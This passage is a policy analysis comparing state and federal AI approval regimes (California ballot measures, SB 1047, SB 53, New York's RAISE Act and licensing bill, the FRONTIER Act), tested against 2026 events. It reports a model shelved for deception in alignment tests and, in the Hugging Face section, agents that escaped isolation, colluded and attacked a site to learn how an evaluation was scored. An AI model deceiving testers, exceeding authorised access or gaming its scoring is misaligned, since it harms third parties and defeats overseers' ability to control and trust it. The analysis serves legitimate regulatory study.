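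Colorado's AI law was the only state law the order named. xAI sued over it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how AI affected groups such as races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would not apply to a commission that reviewed biosecurity.

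Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a new proposal from the administration still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). No court is known to have ruled on xAI's constitutional claims. The repeal suggests a lawsuit can help defeat a state law without a judgment, although legislators had already delayed the law and were trying to amend it before xAI sued.

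The order does not seem to have discouraged other states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed the order.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

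Obernolte's July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would ban a narrower set of state laws, but with no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The auditing category includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model.

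That wording would end most of the approval powers that states have considered, but it leaves some surprising gaps.

| State power | Likely effect of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| A licence or certificate based on catastrophic risk | Displaced |
| New York's registration of developers | Unclear, because the ban covers "new" obligations but also forbids states to "enforce" them |
| An emergency order to stop a model | Unclear, because the order is not disclosure, auditing or reporting |
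| SB 27's fixed delay on using new models for AI research | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Approval based only on job losses | Probably survives |
| California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI | Probably survives, because it rests on general charity law |

A state might therefore be free to ban a type of model outright but not to review models one at a time. Courts could strike down the ban too, by finding that it obstructed the federal scheme. They could also let a state keep an approval power that served a different purpose from the federal law. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, although federal law controlled nuclear safety, because the state's reasons were economic. A California commission could try to justify its approval power by pointing to job losses,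 but a court would become suspicious if the commission kept citing unemployment to block models that worried its security experts.

The bill contains no approval power of its own, and models would not need a licence. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement, and the largest would have to hire federally licensed verifiers to assess their safety practices at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours but would have no power to stop the model.

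The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The company could ask the department for a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time. If the Secretary suspended a model on March 1, the provisional order and a first final order could keep it suspended until mid-July, and neither would need a judge's approval.

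This is a much stronger emergency power than Oldham's, which expires after 14 days unless the commission holds a hearing. It reaches training in every state and covers later models that learn substantially from the suspended one. Anyone bound by the order could owe $10 million for each day they defied it, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. But the power requires an imminent danger, so the Secretary could not hold back a model merely because its developer had failed to show that it was safe.

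The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could prevent informal interventions like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, if the government gave that kind of risk as its reason.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill he considered too strict. Some federal legislators want to go further than the FRONTIER Act, as the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models shows.

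### State or federal approval

A federal regulator would be better placed to approve frontier models. It could still oversee a training run that moved from California to Texas, and a developer would need one decision instead of several that might conflict. It would also have better access to classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. New York's AI office, by contrast, had barely begun hiring in September.

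The best argument for state approval is that there is no federal regulator for frontier AI. Congress has discussed the subject for years without creating one, while California and New York have passed laws, found faults in them and started to propose fixes. CSIS sees the states as useful test beds for a later federal law. A state approval regime could show how long reviews of frontier models take and what evidence developers can produce, which nobody now knows. But a mistake in California would do a lot of damage, because it would affect several of the world's leading developers at once.

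Federal control also concentrates power in one administration. A watchdog group has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If a president favoured one developer or ignored a danger, a state with its own powers could still act. But a governor could also use those powers to punish a developer for political reasons. Since either regulator could refuse approval, adding a state regulator would protect the public from lax approval more than it would protect companies from abuse.

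Congress could give both the federal government and the states a role. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers for breaking federal rules, which would add enforcement without adding a second set of standards. Congress could also let a state keep stricter rules with federal permission, as the Clean Air Act has long allowed California to do for car emissions. But a state could lose that permission, as California did in 2025 when Congress and President Trump revoked several of its permissions.

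The order in which Congress acts matters most. If Congress created a working federal approval system and then displaced state licences, it would replace one safeguard with a broader one. The FRONTIER Act would instead forbid state approvals tied to catastrophic risk and require no federal approval, so a developer could release a model without anyone's permission until the danger became imminent.

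## How the designs differ, tested on the same events

The table compares the three ballot measures with four bills: SB 1047 as Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, and New York's licensing bill. Only SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law.

| Design | Basis for coverage | Who appoints the decision-makers | What triggers review | If the regulator is silent | Longest delay | Funding | Largest penalty |
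|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commission | Research in California, size and capability | Governor (3), attorney general (2), legislature (2) | Any capability expansion | Company proceeds after 14 or 45 days | 180 days, after a 45-day review | Fees and up to 0.5% of California revenue | 20% of California revenue during the violation |
| Charitable Trust Oversight Board | Use of charitable assets | Governor (2), attorney general (2), three other elected officials (1 each) | Any material capability expansion | Company waits | No limit | Fees, partly based on charitable assets | Recapture fee, probably at least $167 billion for OpenAI |
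| Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission | Public benefit or nonprofit status, plus spending on computation | Official accounts do not name them | Any substantial capability expansion | Company apparently waits | No stated limit | 1% to 2% of California revenue | 100% of a year's gross revenue |
| SB 1047 as introduced | Training compute, or similar performance | No board; a division of the Department of Technology | Nothing; developers certify their own models | Company proceeds | None without a court order | Fees | 30% of the model's development cost, for a repeat violation |
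| SB 53 | Training compute, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No new body | Nothing | Company proceeds | None | State budget | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Governor, who chooses the head of the Department of Financial Services | Nothing beyond registration | Company proceeds once it has registered | None | Developers share the office's costs | $3 million for a repeat violation |
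| New York licensing bill | High-risk uses, at a company of any size | Governor, who chooses the secretary of state | Operating a system, or changing it | Company waits for a first licence; most changes go ahead after 30 business days | No limit for a first licence | Licence fees | The company's gain or the damage it caused, whichever is greater |

Even the first version of SB 1047, which has a reputation as the strictest of the California bills, let developers proceed without permission. DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024) describes a safety determination that developers would have made themselves before training.

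The New York licensing bill is the only one whose general penalty rises with the harm. If a developer broke the rules and its model caused $2 billion of damage, the developer could owe $2 billion. Under the RAISE Act, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation would be $3 million.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

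OpenAI stopped this release without an order from any state. This comparison considers what each regulator could have done if OpenAI had instead planned to release the model on October 15. It assumes that every design was in force with a working regulator and that the model met every size threshold.

The Charitable Trust Oversight Board would have been in the best position. OpenAI would have needed to complete its application by July 17 to expect a decision in time, and the board could have extended its review until it saw the test results. Those results would have given it an easy reason to refuse, because Ramarao lists a failure to implement adequate safety measures among the grounds for refusal. The Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission could presumably have refused too, although the official accounts of that measure don't list any grounds for doing so.

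The AI Safety Commission's timetable could have given it worse evidence about OpenAI if the company was uncertified, and so more closely supervised, than if it was certified. An uncertified OpenAI would have had to give notice by August 31, possibly before it had finished the tests, while a certified one could have waited until October 1, when it knew the results. Oldham does not expressly require a company to correct a notice when later tests contradict it, so the commission would have had to ask for a correction.

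Even with the results, this commission might have been unable to act. It could have delayed an uncertified OpenAI only if a certified rival had shown a better practice. Stopping a certified OpenAI would have required an emergency order, and deception in tests would probably not have been enough evidence of an imminent loss of control to justify one.

SB 1047 as introduced targeted other dangers. Benesch explains that developers had to test enough to reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", such as help with biological weapons, but a model can deceive its testers without having one. The Frontier Model Division might also have learned of the problem months late because, according to Digital Policy Alert, its role was to review developers' annual reports.

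Under SB 53, OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never released. Morrison Foerster (2025) lists failure to follow a company's own safety framework among the violations that carry a penalty, so releasing the model would have risked a penalty only if OpenAI's framework prohibited releasing a model with such results. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, would have added little.

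Under the New York State Assembly's licensing bill, the outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra would have depended on how the secretary of state classified it. The bill requires a supplemental licence for each additional high-risk system a company develops and sets no deadline for the decision. But if the model was only an upgrade of a licensed system, a request filed at the start of September would have counted as approved by mid-October unless the secretary refused it or extended the review. The company would have had to include its own assessment of new risks in the request.

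The designs also differ on who decides when a developer may release a shelved model or its replacement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it had needed the Oversight Board's approval and had completed its application on October 1, the decision would have been due on December 30. Those extra weeks would have been worthwhile only if the new model still had the old faults.

A veto could also have made the tests less informative. OpenAI measured the model against its own standards and acted on the result. If failing an internal test led a regulator to refuse approval, a developer would have a reason to set an easier test. Carpenter and Ezell expect approval regulation to produce more testing, but this depends on the regulator choosing the tests or sending someone to watch them. A regulator that relies on the company's choice of tests could end up with less evidence than the company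 would have produced voluntarily.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

The July attack happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored.

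The agents did this inside a company's test, so a regulator that reviewed only public releases would have had no decision to make. It might have seen the model months later, or never if the company kept it internal. The next table shows what each design would have offered instead.

| Design | Chance to act before the test | How the state would have found out | What it could have done then |
|---|---|---|---|
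| AI Safety Commission | Before training, and before the test if the test counted as an expansion | No fixed deadline for reporting incidents | Issue an emergency order |
| Charitable Trust Oversight Board | Before training | Annual report, unless its regulations required a faster one | Halt the testing for ten days |
| Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission | Before training | Audits, or reports under its regulations | Issue an emergency order |
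| SB 1047 as introduced | None | Incident report from the developer | Ask a court for an order |
| SB 53 | None | No report required, on the state's reading | Investigate and sue under other laws |
| RAISE Act | None | Probably no report required | Investigate and sue under other laws |
| New York licensing bill | None, if the system was not yet in use | Malfunction report, but only from a licensed company | Issue a stop order |

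The ballot measures would have let a regulator intervene earliest, but mostly at the wrong time. OpenAI could have shown the regulator its plans before training, but neither would have known what the agents would do. The failure came later, in how the company ran a test. A regulator that approved the training run and then waited for the release application would also have missed it.

An approval power would therefore have helped mainly through its conditions. The Oversight Board could have approved the training run on condition that OpenAI isolate its agents to a set standard and let outsiders monitor the tests. Ramarao also requires the board to write rules on safety testing and incident reporting. Without such rules, OpenAI would only have had to list the attack in its next annual capability report, which must cover incidents and near misses. An employee could have reported the attack sooner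 through the board's confidential channel.

The AI Safety Commission might have been able to review the test itself. Oldham's interim list of capability expansions includes letting a system work for more than 24 hours without a human check-in and removing safety measures that earlier versions had. He does not limit either to products that customers use, and the commission's authority expressly covers evaluation in California. A two-day test of unsupervised agents could therefore have required 45 days' notice. But testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model could do if misused, so the same rule could delay research that reveals dangers. The exemption for minor changes would help only if the test did not materially increase risk, so it would not cover the riskiest tests, for which notice matters most.

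New York's licensing bill requires a licence only once a system is "performing functions for its intended purpose", which would usually exclude a test. If the agents had been running a system for which OpenAI already held a licence, the company might have had to report the malfunction. The bill requires a report when a malfunction could harm a "person", and it defines companies as persons, so harm to Hugging Face would count. It sets no deadline for the report.

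The attack also strengthens the case for SB 1047's shutdown requirement. A shutdown control could have limited the damage once someone noticed, though it would not have prevented the agents from escaping. A CSIS analysis that ended in June 2026, a month before the attack, found that the requirement had been one of the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. New York's older licensing bill does require controls that can safely stop a system "within a reasonable time".

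### The case for approval in advance

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, based its case on three features of frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and the capabilities can spread quickly to others. It concluded that voluntary standards were unlikely to be enough and suggested that governments consider licensing the release of frontier models and perhaps their development.

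Each feature makes it harder to rely on punishment afterwards. Compensation can repair a damaged computer network but cannot revive people killed by a pathogen. Once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, the threat of a lawsuit also stops deterring further harm. A start-up worth $10 billion would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one.

Requiring approval can also protect a cautious company from its competitors. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals could keep selling their best models. A company in a weaker financial position might have released the model anyway. If every developer had to pass the same review, a cautious developer would lose less business to its rivals. This argument supports only a law that covers the whole industry, not the two ballot measures based on charitable assets and corporate form.

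The idea returned to federal politics in 2026. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and that its restricted release in April led the White House to briefly explore government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June executive order made participation voluntary. Still, an administration opposed to AI regulation considered something like drug approval within weeks of seeing one model's abilities, which suggests the political obstacles could weaken quickly after a worse event.

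### The case against, and the replies

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2023) argued that proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing often did not fit the harms they were supposed to prevent, and that governments might lack the technical and institutional means to carry them out. It also warned that licensing could reduce competition.

More generally, officials have a reason to refuse too often, because everyone can see a disaster caused by a model they approved, but nobody knows about a cure that a blocked model would have helped to find. Mythos shows that delay can also reduce safety, because a model that finds vulnerabilities can help defenders fix them before attackers use them. Deadlines and written reasons reduce the bias towards refusal but don't remove it. A regulator could preserve some of the benefit by letting hospitals, software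 maintainers and other defenders use a model during the review.

The remaining objections concern how a state regulator would work in practice.

#### Lack of expertise

Developers know far more about their models than state officials do, and they can pay much higher salaries. The usual proposal is for states to rely on outside evaluators.

CSIS reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation and that a Michigan bill would do the same. California added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. Outside evaluation would give a regulator better evidence, but officials would still need to know enough to recognise a poor evaluation, and they would have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

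#### Capture and political abuse

A regulator that deals with five or six companies may come to share their views, especially if its staff hope to work for them. It may also use its power against companies its leaders dislike. The Reason Foundation's objection to executive power under the RAISE Act applies much more strongly to the ballot measures, two of which let the regulator define most of the changes it reviews.

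Companies can influence legislators as well as regulators, so a law that creates no regulator is still open to industry influence. After lobbying by technology companies, late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Where there is a regulator, splitting the appointment of its members among several officials helps, because no single official can fill it with friends or enemies of the industry. Ramarao's design does this best, with five appointing officials and a public list of candidates. Once the members are in office, public reasons for their decisions and independent courts matter more.

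#### Protection of established companies

Compliance takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A long review can also ruin a start-up that has one product, while Google has income from its other businesses. Size thresholds partly address this objection. The National Law Review describes the RAISE Act as narrowly focused on models defined by extraordinarily high computing power, and few small companies can afford to train such models.

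The threshold doesn't help a new company that has just crossed it, which is the kind most likely to challenge the leaders. Oldham's commission would make that company's position worse, because delay orders are meant to stop companies with weaker protections from getting ahead of certified ones. The new company could earn a certificate too, but only by matching the best practice in all five harm categories. Public help could reduce the disadvantage. According to Digital Policy Alert, SB 1047 as introduced would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on safe deployment and equitable innovation. This would have helped researchers more than companies trying to train frontier models.

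#### Relocation

A company could escape Oldham's measure by moving most of its researchers out of California. An anti-evasion clause would let the commission disregard transactions designed mainly to escape the law, but only while the company kept operations in the state.

Ramarao's measure is much harder to escape. It treats a company as connected to California if it meets any one of five tests, including having 100 employees there and earning more than $10 million a year from Californian sources. OpenAI could move every researcher to Texas and still be connected because Californians pay for ChatGPT. A company is unlikely to abandon such a large market to avoid a review. Tying approval to sales therefore works well against relocation for models that companies sell, but not for models they keep for their own use.

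#### Models with open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a licence has little effect, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Foreign developers publish strong models too. If a comparable foreign model appears within months, California's refusal to license a model may only delay the danger while causing a local company to lose its lead.

Software companies could still use those months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and laboratories that make DNA could use them to improve their screening. The argument for review is strongest just before a company publishes weights, which is when Oldham's measure requires notice.

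New York's bill handles open models clumsily. It treats the platform that hosts publicly accessible code as the "operator" of a high-risk system, so Hugging Face could need a licence and an ethics board for models that other people wrote. The bill also makes it a felony to wilfully spread a high-risk system's source code beyond control without written permission, though a developer could argue that publishing weights alone does not break that rule.

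#### The speed of releases

A developer that releases a model every two months would fall almost four releases behind if Oldham's commission delayed it for the maximum of 225 days from its notice. A review could also take longer than training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 describes a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take less than 12 days. Even the 45 days for an ordinary review would be almost four times as long.

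The largest runs take longer, which gives a regulator time to start its review while the company is still training. Regulators do not need to examine every version from scratch. ControlAI's automatic approval of similar models would spare them some work, and Ramarao requires expedited procedures for companies that comply. These shortcuts work well for small changes but are dangerous if regulators judge similarity by compute or size alone, because a modest amount of extra training can give a model a new ability. A regulator would need quick tests for the most serious dangers before it allowed a shortcut.

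### Where developers and the public stand

Some of the largest AI companies supported licensing before legislators took it seriously. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license AI models above a certain level of capability. Microsoft also proposed licences for highly capable models that year. Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

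OpenAI later changed its position. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A year later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request, accepting in practice what it had opposed as a legal requirement. It has since asked California to adopt stricter monitoring and security requirements, but not licensing.

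Anthropic opposed Oldham's measures and has proposed its own framework for legislators, which CSIS describes as a set of disclosure duties for only the largest developers. CSIS finds it surprising that the framework omits security measures to protect model weights. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in 2024, are similarly light. CSIS interprets this as a preference for flexible rules more than a wish to do less about safety. The evidence fits either motive, because flexible rules let companies choose cheaper methods as well as better ones.

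No leading developer is currently known to support a state licence. Developers' opposition is weak evidence about whether licensing would work, since they would bear its costs, and so was their earlier support, since a licence could have protected them from new competitors.

The public is more favourable to strict rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group focused on technological competition, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 72 percent said independent experts should conduct safety tests. In a Future of Life Institute poll that October, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and its question was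 about systems more powerful than today's.

None of these questions mentioned a state commission or what people might lose from a delay. A person who wants AI companies to follow safety rules may still object if California withholds a useful model for six months. The polls are stronger evidence of public support for compulsory independent testing than for a veto, but most of the designs in the table do not clearly require such testing.
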